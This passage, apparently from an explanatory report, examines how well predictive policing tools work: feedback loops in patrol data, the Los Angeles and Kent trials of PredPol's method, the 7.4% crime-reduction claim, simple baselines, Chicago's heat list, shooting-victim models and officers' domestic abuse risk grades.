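Now suppose the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the east and 11% of visits to the west. The west has 52.4% of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. But each extra ball for the west leads to more visits there, which add more balls. The researchers prove that the officer will end up going to the west every day.

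This result describes where the process ends, which can take a very long time to reach. With these numbers, the west would on average reach its correct share after about four and a half years and 60% after nearly two centuries. The loop runs much faster if the gap in crime is wider or if the tool discards old crimes, as real ones do. Ensign and colleagues tested an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, using estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending the officer only to the neighbourhood with 56.7% of the drug use.

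The Oakland data came from the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose simulation Lum summarises in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They ran PredPol's published method on the city's drug-crime records and compared the results with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. In the simulation, the software kept sending police back to the same areas, mostly poor and non-white ones. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the top neighbourhood and 7 in one that the Ensign team picked at random, yet estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Drug use is not the same as street dealing, but a gap of 87 to 1 in the records must largely reflect where police were looking.

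Ensign and colleagues propose ignoring a larger share of the crimes found in places the police visit often. If the officer spends 90% of days in the east, the tool ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the west. Over 1,000 days with a 10% chance of finding a crime in either place, the officer finds about 90 in the east and 10 in the west, and the correction leaves about 9 from each. In simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the true proportions. PredPol's forecasts also improved, although they still varied a lot between runs. A police force could filter its data this way without seeing the vendor's code.

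The correction works only if the records show who found each crime. Plainfield's records did not, as The Markup reported. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the same rate as it occurs. That assumption fails if they search more people in one neighbourhood than in the other.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler replied in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that PredPol's software does not work like the Oakland simulation. They pointed out that most place-based tools use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery, and not drug arrests. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol, but the Ensign model largely supports their argument. In the 10% and 11% example, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the west eventually gets 53.6% of patrols under the formula, slightly more than the correct 52.4%. Only about 6% of the crimes known to police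 come to their attention because officers were at the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If discovered crimes had that weight, the error would be under a tenth of a percentage point.

These calculations assume that victims in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crimes, which was not true in Bogotá. For a burglary tool, uneven reporting is therefore probably a bigger problem than feedback. Ensign and colleagues are more worried about feedback. They stress that reports from the public weaken the loop but don't remove it, and when they ran PredPol's method on both kinds of data, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

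The founders also had arrest data from Los Angeles, where officers had patrolled boxes chosen by the software on some days and by police analysts on others. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts', but the software's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. This is reassuring for tools that use reports of burglary and car theft, although the data did not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. If the software had learned from arrests, the doubling would have counted as evidence that its boxes were right. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a tool uses arrests, or crimes that police have discretion over.

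Going back to hot-spot maps would not remove the feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found feedback with both hot-spot maps and PredPol's method. PredPol's method was on average fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, and in some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. However, the simulation treats the city's recorded crimes as the true ones and assumes that police detect crimes but never prevent them.

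### Crimes that a patrol prevents

Patrols prevent some crime, which makes a good forecast look worse. Suppose a tool flags 20 boxes for a night and burglars would have struck in 9 of them. Police patrol all 20 and prevent the burglaries in 3 of the 9, so the records show burglaries in only 6 boxes and a precision of 30% instead of 45%. A simple baseline, such as a list of last year's worst blocks, might have picked 20 other boxes, with burglaries in 8. Nobody patrolled those boxes, so none of the burglaries were prevented. The baseline's precision is then 40%, and it looks more accurate than the tool.

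A one-third reduction is plausible. Akpinar and colleagues cite a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. With drug crime, a patrol is likely to raise the forecast's score rather than lower it, because officers who go to a flagged corner find drugs there and the forecast counts as a hit.

A silent test avoids both problems because officers do not see the forecasts and so patrol as they would have anyway. Researchers have run such tests in Los Angeles and Kent.

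If officers already have the forecasts, the tester can exclude the boxes they visited, as The Markup did in Plainfield. That worked because the visits were few and coincidental. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference. None of the 44 robbery and assault forecasts that coincided with a patrol was followed by a matching crime, but at a precision of 0.6%, 44 forecasts without a patrol would probably have produced none either.

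If officers follow the software, leaving out the boxes they visited would bias the test. They would go first to the boxes that the tool ranked highest, so the test would cover mainly its lower-ranked forecasts. Patrols would also affect the remaining boxes, because, as Brantingham and colleagues note, their deterrent effect lasts for a while after officers leave and seems to spread to nearby streets. The tester also needs logs of where officers went, and The Markup got enough of them only from Plainfield.

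A silent test still relies on reported crimes. Ordinary patrols also continue while it runs, so a burglary tool scores lower for flagging streets where patrols already prevent burglaries, while a drug tool scores higher for flagging streets where police already make arrests. The drug tool could therefore pass by predicting police activity rather than drug crime. The result may also stop holding once officers use the forecasts, because their patrols then change both the crime and the records that the tool learns from.

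Person-based forecasts are harder to test this way, since officers may already know the people with high scores and be watching them. Researchers have tried to correct statistically for outcomes that police action hides, for example in domestic abuse data.

### Which records could support a minimum standard

Police records are most useful for crimes that victims usually report and police seldom discover themselves. The percentages below come from Tapp and Coen, who did not include drug offences because their survey covers crimes against respondents or their households.

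| Crime | Police learned of it, 2023 | Police learned of it, 2024 | Could the records support a minimum standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 72% | 75% | Yes |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | Yes, with a local check on reporting |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | Yes, with a local check on reporting |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% | Only if reporting is similar across the city |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% | No |
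| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% | No |
| Drug offences | not covered | not covered | No |

The Pittsburgh researchers made a similar choice. They forecast serious offences partly because reports of these depend less on whether police are present (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020). Homicide records are probably the most complete, but killings are so rare that testing forecasts of them in one city could take years.

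The source of each record matters as much as the type of crime. A test could use calls from the public and leave out arrests, stops and other records that begin with an officer's decision, if the force's database distinguishes the two. Police should also record every offence in an incident. Plainfield recorded only the most serious one, so a break-in that ended in a killing would appear as a murder, and a correct burglary forecast would count as a miss.

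Testing a person-based tool against who gets shot is much better than testing it against who gets arrested. In Pasco County, deputies kept visiting the people on their list, so an arrest would have been poor evidence that the list was right.

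## Do place-based tools beat rules of thumb and crime analysts?

Anyone with usable crime records can score a list of places against them, whether the list came from software, a spreadsheet or a police analyst. How well a tool scores depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Maidstone, a police division in Kent, PredPol's method captured 85 times as much crime as randomly placed boxes would have, but only 1.4 times as much as a police analyst did. A chief deciding whether to buy the software needs the comparison with the analyst.

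### What a tool has to beat

An invented town with 16 blocks illustrates how the simpler alternatives work. Police recorded 20 burglaries there last year and have enough cars to patrol two blocks.

| Burglaries last year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocks chosen at random are the easiest comparison to beat. Two randomly chosen blocks make up an eighth of the town, so on average they will contain 12.5% of the next year's burglaries.

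A harder test is to compare the tool with a list of last year's worst blocks, which anyone can make by sorting a spreadsheet. Here the list is B2, with six burglaries, and C4, with five. Suppose that this year there are again 20 burglaries, four of them in B2 and two in C4. The list captures six of the 20, or 30%, for a PAI of 2.4. If a vendor's software flags two blocks and captures seven burglaries, the vendor can truthfully advertise that it captures almost three times as much crime as chance would, even though it captures only one more burglary than the list.

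A density map counts each crime towards nearby places too, with less weight the farther away they are. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) describes it as an established method in criminology and police practice. A crude version gives each block its own burglaries plus half of those in the blocks that share a side with it. B2 scores 10, B3 scores 6.5, and C4, whose neighbours had few burglaries, scores 5.5. Police following the map would send the second car to B3 instead of C4. That is a good choice if burglars roam the neighbourhood, but not if they keep returning to C4 because of something there, such as a broken back gate.

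A weighted count gives recent crimes more weight than older ones. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes one that researchers used to choose beats for a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia. Crimes in the past year had a weight of 1, those in the year before 0.5, and those in the year before that 0.25. If B3 had six burglaries in each of the two earlier years and C4 had none, B3 would score 3 + 3 + 1.5 = 7.5 and C4 would score 5.

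PredPol's earthquake-style method is a more elaborate weighted count. In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the expected rate of crime in a box is:

λ = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, t is the present, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same box. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days. If crimes set off no further crimes, θ is zero and the method ranks boxes by their crime over the past year, as the spreadsheet does. Any advantage over the spreadsheet must therefore come from the second half of the formula.

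The last comparison is with a map drawn by a trained analyst, who may know things that no crime database contains. If police have just arrested the man who committed the five burglaries in C4, the analyst can drop that block, while the sorted list still flags it. An analyst's map takes the most work to produce but is not always the most accurate.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared the earthquake-style method with working police analysts. For each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and an analyst each placed 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, in the same police division. A crime counted as captured only if it happened inside a box during the shift. The crimes were mainly burglary and vehicle crime, with criminal damage added in Kent.

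In Kent, the test ran on 58 days between January and April 2013, in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions, and officers saw neither map. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, it ran on 234 days between May 2012 and January 2013. Officers there received one map each day, either the algorithm's or the analyst's, chosen at random. The researchers scored the algorithm on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map, and the analyst on the other 117. This was not quite a silent test, because officers were still patrolling one set of boxes. But only 9% of the two sets overlapped, so the patrols probably had little effect on the scores.

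The researchers also calculated afterwards how much crime a simple tally of the previous three or seven days' incidents would have captured. The figures below are capture rates.

| | Maidstone | Sevenoaks | Southwest Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Tally of the last 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Tally of the last 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
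| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Algorithm compared with analyst | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |

The algorithm outperformed the analysts in all three places, but the gap looks smaller as a number of crimes. In Southwest, the algorithm captured 46 crimes in 117 days and the analyst captured 20, a difference of about one crime every four or five days. With 40 forecasts a day, the algorithm's precision there was about 1%, so nearly all of its boxes had no crime.

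The evidence from Kent is thinner, resting on 18 extra crimes in Maidstone and 16 in Sevenoaks. The researchers also used a one-sided statistical test, which checks only whether the algorithm did better. On the more usual two-sided test, the Maidstone result would just miss significance at the conventional 5% level.

The researchers were not neutral. Of the seven, two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the company ties, and the random draw made it harder to favour one side. But no independent team has published a repeat of this comparison of the algorithm with working analysts on the same scale.

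### Where the 7.4% comes from

The claim that PredPol's method cuts crime by 7.4% comes from the same paper. It is based on a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, which covered 510 days in all. Each day a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The two looked identical, and neither officers nor their commanders knew which they had. Officers visited the boxes on the map when they had time, for an average of 31 minutes per box per day.

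The algorithm's boxes again captured about twice as much crime, 4.2% compared with 2.2%. To find out whether the patrols prevented any, the researchers fitted a straight line relating each day's crime in a division to the minutes that officers had spent in the boxes:

crimes that day = division's usual number − 0.00098 × minutes in the algorithm's boxes

On this estimate, every 1,000 minutes of patrol led to about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction from the expected 58.2. The estimated effect for the analysts' boxes was about half as large, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

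The 7.4% compares patrols in the algorithm's boxes with no patrols in any boxes. The trial set aside no days without box patrols, so the 58.2 comes from extending the line to zero minutes. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps, a much stronger result that the paper's numbers do not support. The two estimated effects differ by 0.00051 crimes per minute, but chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 0.00067 (its standard error). The trial therefore did not show that officers with the algorithm's map prevented more crime than officers with the analysts' map.

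The line has a more basic problem. The random draw determined which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they were free, and police are less likely to be free on days with a lot of crime. Quiet days would then have more patrol minutes and fewer crimes even if the patrols had no effect. This would affect the algorithm's days and the analysts' days alike, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it could account for some or all of the 7.4%.

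CrimeSolutions lists the programme as no longer active and rates it "Promising", the grade it gives when the evidence includes at least one good randomised trial.

### Was the analyst a fair opponent?

One analyst placed all 80 daily boxes in Kent, and each Los Angeles division had its own analyst. The silent tests therefore compared an algorithm with two people. A different analyst in Southwest might have halved or doubled the gap in accuracy. With one person at each site, nobody can separate that analyst's skill from the limits of analysts in general.

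The analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the boxes and concentrated on places linked to known prolific offenders, such as their homes and workplaces. This follows British police doctrine, which discourages chasing crimes with no link to a known offender. The Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours and put their boxes around clusters of crime from the past week. The Southwest analyst's boxes captured 20 crimes, while boxes chosen by counting crimes over the past seven days would have captured 27. That difference could be chance, but the analyst's extra work did not produce a large improvement.

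The analysts may have struggled partly because of the task. Analysts usually advise on a problem or a neighbourhood, but the trial asked them to pick 20 exact squares each shift. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the squares they chose were in places that had no crime during the experiment. Mohler and colleagues suggest that picking so many places may strain working memory.

The analysts also moved their boxes far more often. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. This suggests that the algorithm did better largely because it kept returning to places with a long record of crime, as a list of last year's worst boxes would, while the analyst followed the latest reports.

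The trial did not test a list based on a year of crime data. Its tallies covered three and seven days, while the algorithm had a year of data. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat ordinary hot-spot maps on past data, so the algorithm might well have beaten a year-long list too. But the paper doesn't show by how much, which matters to a force that could make such a list in a spreadsheet.

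There is still a good case for comparing the algorithm with analysts. They were working staff with local knowledge and the ordinary pressures of the job, and officers would have had their maps if there were no algorithm. Many forces have less than that. In a survey that the paper cites, only 56% of US police departments serving 50,000 to 100,000 people regularly used crime mapping and similar analysis. Comparing the algorithm with an analyst's map therefore shows what a force would gain over its present practice, but not whether its analyst could achieve the same gain for free by ranking places by the past year's crime.

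### Past crime is hard to beat

A study of robberies in Dallas included the comparison that the Los Angeles and Kent trials lacked. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) divided the city into cells 200 feet square and forecast where robberies would happen over the long term. They tested the commercial version of Risk Terrain Modeling, which bases its forecasts on bars, bus stops and other risky features of places, alongside a density map, a count of earlier robberies in each cell, and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

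The random forest was far more accurate than Risk Terrain Modeling and the density map, but only slightly more accurate than the count. Wheeler (2020) adds in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* that the count alone greatly outperformed Risk Terrain Modeling on several measures.

Risk Terrain Modeling does badly because it treats similar places alike. A typical rule marks the area within 800 feet of every subway entrance as riskier, although most entrances are fairly safe and a few are dangerous. The count of past crimes distinguishes them because robberies have already happened at the dangerous ones. The method also produces few distinct scores. With two risk factors, say bars and subway entrances, a cell can be near neither, near a bar, near an entrance, or near both, so every cell gets one of four scores. Adding factors increases the number of combinations, but the model still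 does not estimate how one factor changes the effect of another.

Two points count in the method's favour. Wheeler and Steenbeek did not test the product itself, because they had to rebuild it from public descriptions and could not reproduce one setting exactly. They did include demographic data, which improved its forecasts considerably. More importantly, the method's designers also want to help a city work out why a place is dangerous, which a count of past robberies cannot do. If a map links robberies to check-cashing stores, the city can talk to the owners or improve the lighting outside. Wheeler accepts this advantage, but it matters less when a force only wants to know where to send a car tonight.

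Dallas police were interested in buying the software at the time. Wheeler, who had done the work unpaid, asked whether they wanted it and says little came of this, though the city later used the method. The city's official hot spots had been 54 areas averaging more than a square mile each, about a fifth of Dallas in total. A police force that starts with areas that large could probably gain a good deal just by drawing smaller ones, whichever method it used.

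Lee, O and Eck (2020), in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, built a forecasting method that runs in Microsoft Excel, where anyone can check each step. It ranks places by how regularly crime has returned to them, then breaks ties by how much crime they had in the latest period. In the weekly version that other researchers have tested, a block that had one burglary in each of six weeks ranks above a block that had six burglaries in a single week, whereas a simple count would rank them equal.

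Lee and colleagues tested the method in Portland and Cincinnati, reported high accuracy in both, and concluded that researchers should reconsider earlier forecasting models. Lee and O (2020) reported similar results for Colorado Springs. The inventors ran these tests themselves, so the results need the same caution as those of PredPol's founders, though the inventors have less to gain because their spreadsheet is free.

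### Newer models rarely face the simplest test

Machine learning has improved greatly since the Los Angeles trials, so a modern model might have a wider lead. The strongest recent test at the scale of a patrol is by Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*. They trained a neural network on past crime, census data and records of how many people visited each area. They used it to forecast crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, in cells of 0.077 square miles, about nine times the size of a PredPol box.

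When the network forecast crimes of all types together, it flagged more than 65% of the cells and periods in which a crime occurred, while two older statistical methods, logistic regression and a random forest, flagged less than 30%. But each method flagged a cell whenever it put the chance of crime above one half, so they flagged different numbers of cells. Logistic regression had almost the same precision as the network, so it must have flagged about half as many cells or fewer. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method picks the best 20 cells, which is what a force with a fixed number of cars needs to know. The result still counts somewhat in the network's favor, because flagging more cells usually lowers precision and here it did not.

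Precision was below 10% in every city. It rose to about 50% when Albors Zumel and colleagues also counted a forecast as correct if a crime occurred in any neighbouring cell, but a cell and its eight neighbours cover about 0.7 square miles, a large area for one patrol to watch. They did not test a list of each city's busiest cells. They also left out earthquake-style models because, they said, a fair comparison would require further work on their own network.

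Studies that use language models have a similar gap. *LLMODE* (2026) tests a forecaster built on a language model, using data that include robbery and burglary in New York. It lists 11 rival methods, all neural networks or language models, and scores them by the average error in the number of crimes. Like everyday accuracy, that measure can reward a model for forecasting almost no crime anywhere. In *CrimeMind* (2025), simulated people controlled by language models move around a virtual city and commit crimes. The researchers report that this predicts hot spots better than older simulations and deep-learning models in several American cities. A police force cannot infer from these comparisons that either model beats last year's list.

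A general-purpose chatbot model is not an easy substitute for a crime forecasting tool. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) tested how well three language models, including GPT-5.4, could estimate crime levels by area without training for the task. Adding data on how people move around the city improved the models' estimates of income fairly consistently but had mixed effects on their estimates of crime. The paper suggests that reported crime depends partly on how each city records it. Police already have those records, which are a much better starting point than a model's guesses based on an area's surroundings.

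### The winner changes from city to city

The most thorough independent test of simple methods comes from Queensland. In *Assessing the viability and utility of predictive policing in Australia*, Birks, Townsley and Hart (2023) used police records of burglary, theft of vehicles and theft from vehicles in Brisbane, neighbouring Logan and the smaller northern city of Townsville. They made 313 weekly forecasts covering 2011 to 2016, dividing each area into cells 140 metres square and flagging the top 1% of cells each week.

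They compared three methods. The first was an ordinary density map based on three months of crime, which in their experience is about what analysts use. The second was a density map that gave recent crimes more weight. It used only a few weeks of data, because burglaries and vehicle crimes tended to follow one another within about 200 metres and one to four weeks. They updated these distance and time settings every year. The third was the spreadsheet method of Lee and colleagues, using 52 weeks of data.

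For all three types of crime, the spreadsheet method captured more than any other method in Brisbane and Logan, but less than any other in Townsville. The two density maps often performed similarly, and when they differed, the recency-weighted map captured more. In Townsville, the 1% of cells it flagged contained about 48% of burglaries and 39% of vehicle thefts, compared with 46% and 37% for the ordinary map.

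Birks and colleagues think the pattern of crime in each city explains the reversal. Townsville's crime is concentrated in a small area, so a density map does well by spreading risk from each crime to the cells around it. The spreadsheet method scores only cells that have already had crimes, so it misses burglaries next door to earlier ones and, in a city with few crimes, runs out of cells to flag. In Brisbane, where crime is spread over a wide area, it helps to pick out the cells where crime keeps coming back.

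The best method also depended on how much ground the police could cover. When the researchers flagged the top 5% of cells instead of 1%, the recency-weighted map captured the most crime in most comparisons, and the spreadsheet method hardly improved because it had run out of cells to flag. A Brisbane commander with five times as many cars might therefore have chosen a different method.

The ranking of methods can also change over time. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, PredPol's method detected the largest average share of crime over 300 days in seven of the eight scenarios. By the final day, a density map based on a year or more of crime was ahead in six of the eight. A density map based on one month of crime was usually the worst of the three, which again suggests that using only a short crime history is a disadvantage. A six-week sales trial could easily end before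 the ranking changed.

Other work also finds that performance depends on local conditions. *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities* compared burglary forecasts in several cities and found that forecasting was more efficient where burglary was more concentrated. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) presents a single system that adapts to differences between cities by generating different settings for each. The paper reports that the system outperforms existing methods, but a buyer would still need to check the settings it produced for their own city.

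### How much a force can expect to gain

The best available estimate is that an algorithm captures 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts' forecasts do, but it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The gain over a good simple method is usually much smaller. In Dallas, a random forest with a rich set of data was slightly better than a count of past robberies. In Townsville, giving recent crimes more weight added about two percentage points to a capture rate of 46% for burglary, while a method that had performed best in Brisbane made the forecasts worse.

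PredPol's method captured 46 crimes in 117 days in Southwest Los Angeles. If it beat a list of the previous year's worst boxes by 10%, the list would have captured about 42. The software would then have put officers in the right box for roughly one extra crime a month, and they would have prevented only some of those. That might justify a cheap tool in a busy division, but the tool would be hard to justify in Plainfield, where the same kind of software captured eight burglaries in ten months.

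A force cannot tell from any published average which of these cases it resembles. Its result will depend on how concentrated local crime is, how many boxes its officers can cover, and how good its current maps are. It cannot learn any of these from a vendor's result in another city. The force can measure the gain by scoring the software, last year's list and its analyst's map on the same local crimes, with the same number of boxes for each.

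## How accurate are forecasts about individuals, compared with officers' judgement?

The rarity of crime limits the accuracy of forecasts about people as much as that of forecasts about city blocks. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents will be involved in a shooting next year. A tool flags 1,000 people and is right about 100 of them. Its precision is 10%, ten times the 1% base rate, so it has some predictive power. But it has wrongly flagged 900 people and missed 900 who will be involved.

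As with city blocks, overall accuracy hides this. The tool's 1,800 mistakes leave it 98.2% accurate, and flagging nobody would be 99% accurate.

A far better tool would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 will be involved, a tool that flagged 90% of them and cleared 95% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged people who will be involved, would be about 15%.

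### Chicago's list

Chicago's heat list shows that a forecast can be many times better than chance and still nearly always wrong. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied its first version in *Predictions put into practice* (2016) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute working under contract to the city's police. That version scored people by how many of their co-arrestees later became homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of those co-arrestees. Recent arrests counted for more. The formula gave a few people a risk thousands of times that of the general public. The researchers attributed this to the shape of the curve rather than real danger, and scores were capped at "500+". Police staff then edited the ranking, so the 426 people on the list in March 2013 were not exactly the 426 with the highest scores.

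Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list, so its precision and capture rate for homicide were both 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues calculate that people on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but their comparison uses residents with no criminal record. Compared with all 2.7 million Chicagoans, the figure is closer to 50. A more demanding comparison is with the 17,754 people who also had a link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. About 0.4% of them were killed, so the scoring and editing selected people with roughly twice the risk of those a simple check for any link would have found.

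The list did somewhat better on shootings of all kinds. Of the 426 people, 29 (6.8%) became shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting, compared with about 3% of the linked group.

As in Pasco County, however, the list itself may have led to some of the arrests. Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which could explain the difference. The developers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If they counted arrests as involvement, some of that 29% may also have resulted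 from officers consulting the list.

When RAND published its study of version 1 of the Chicago police's predictive risk model, the police announced that they were already using version 5. They replied that the model RAND described was "nothing like the one in current use", and that the current one was very accurate (Chicago Police Department, 2016). The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

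The inspector general called the scores unreliable, meaning they were a poor basis for police work, but did not measure their precision. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so an arrest or a gunshot wound in 2017 changed nobody's score. Some people's records included crimes dated after their deaths, although such errors affected only a small percentage of people.

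The choice of whom to score caused a larger problem. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, 399,412 people by July 2018, but gunshot victims who had never been arrested did not. An arrest could raise a score even if prosecutors dropped the case. Officers also misread what a score meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were.

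### How predictable are shootings?

A better-designed forecast for the same city did much better than the first list. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) forecast only who would be shot in the next 18 months, not who would shoot, because in the early 2010s fewer than 10% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. But police hear about nearly all gunshot wounds, since Illinois requires hospitals to report them.

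The researchers used gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model used 1,411 items of information per person, including age, past arrests and injuries, and the arrests and injuries of people connected to them through earlier incidents. The researchers trained it on earlier periods and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018. The test covered 327,181 people who had at least one arrest or two reports as a victim in the previous 50 months.

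Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot, a precision of 16.6%, compared with a base rate of 0.9% among everyone with a score. But those 83 were only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. When the list was extended to 4,244 people, to match the number of victims, 486 of the people on it were shot, a precision of 11.5%. These numbers are close to those in the invented example above.

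A third of the victims had too little contact with the police to receive a score. The model produced a score for 78% of Black male victims but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. Among people with scores, the forecasts were right on average for Black residents, so about one in ten of those with a forecast risk of 10% became victims. For Hispanic people, the forecasts were somewhat too high at the top of the scale. The 4,244 people on the list were overwhelmingly Black men, especially young ones, and almost none were women, so a programme that relied on the list would miss nearly all the women who were shot.

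Simpler models achieve much of this accuracy. An ordinary linear formula using all 1,411 items identified 443 victims in a list of the same length, compared with 486 for the more complex model. A linear formula using only the ten most useful items identified 419.

Heller and colleagues advise against using their model to direct policing, because it forecasts victims and they have no evidence that the same people are future shooters. READI Chicago, a voluntary programme for men at high risk of gun violence, took names from a closely related model and kept them from the police. Men referred by community outreach workers responded better to the programme, but serious violence fell only among those whom the model also rated as high risk. The outreach workers seem to have chosen men who were likely to accept help, which is a different skill from forecasting who will be shot.

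### What officers predict at a domestic abuse call

Lists like Chicago's are now rare, and the operational use of person-based predictive policing is near zero, according to RAND slides about the Chicago models. But officers in England and Wales forecast individuals' behaviour every day when they grade the risk in domestic abuse cases, and researchers have checked those forecasts against later records.

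At the scene, an officer asks the victim the 27 questions on a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence), which cover matters such as injuries, threats, strangulation and the abuser's drinking. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. There is no formula for the grade, so the officer may use the answers but also relies on professional judgement. A high grade means that serious harm could happen at any time, and the victim is then offered protective services.

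In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) checked officers' risk grades using about 165,000 calls to Greater Manchester Police. They looked for a further incident between the same couple within a year that involved a sexual offence or violence with injury. Such an incident followed 11.8% of calls. In their test sample of about 16,200 calls, it followed 15.6% of the calls that officers had graded high risk and 11.5% of the rest, so a high grade was of very little use in predicting these incidents. Officers had given a lower grade to 88.8% of the calls that were followed by one.

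The grades were 82.3% accurate overall, but grading nobody as high risk would have been 88.2% accurate. Their AUC, a measure of ranking on which a coin flip scores 0.5, was 0.515. With only two grades, the AUC is the average of the share of violent cases that officers graded high (11.2%) and the share of other cases that they did not (91.8%). This score may be slightly unfair to officers, because the researchers merged the standard and medium grades, which discards any skill officers showed in telling those apart. The choice of outcome may also be unfair to them, because they have to consider harm that the researchers could not measure, such as controlling behaviour, and because some victims never call the police again.

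The record is worse for the most serious outcomes. Thornton (2017), of the National Police Chiefs' Council, examined murders in which the police had already had contact with the couple. Officers had not graded the risk as high in any of the 13 cases. When other deadly violence is included, they had given a high grade in six cases, but they had also given 2,721 high grades that no deadly violence followed, so only about one high grade in 450 was correct. Murder is so rare that no method could have reached a high precision, but any useful method should have flagged some of the 13.

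Grading also varied widely between forces. Of the 28 forces for which the police inspectorate had data in 2014, ten graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high risk, and three graded over 80% as high risk.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Officers could defend these results by pointing out that protecting a victim, like patrolling a street, may prevent the violence they predicted, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

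Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier tried to add the prevented attacks back in (*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, 2026). Grogger's slides on the same research explain the method (*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, 2024). Existing corrections required police to send officers to cases at random, which no force does, so the researchers used a causal forest. This method, related to the random forest, groups similar cases and compares those where police intervened with those where they did not within each group.

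The comparison gives an estimated effect for each case. If intervention made violence five percentage points less likely in cases like a particular victim's, the researchers add five points to that victim's observed outcome to estimate what would have happened without the police. They then score the officers against these estimates.

As expected, the correction produced more correct warnings and fewer false alarms, but officers' skill was still low. Some predictions were worse than chance, meaning that officers were more likely to give high grades to victims who would be safe than to those who would be attacked.

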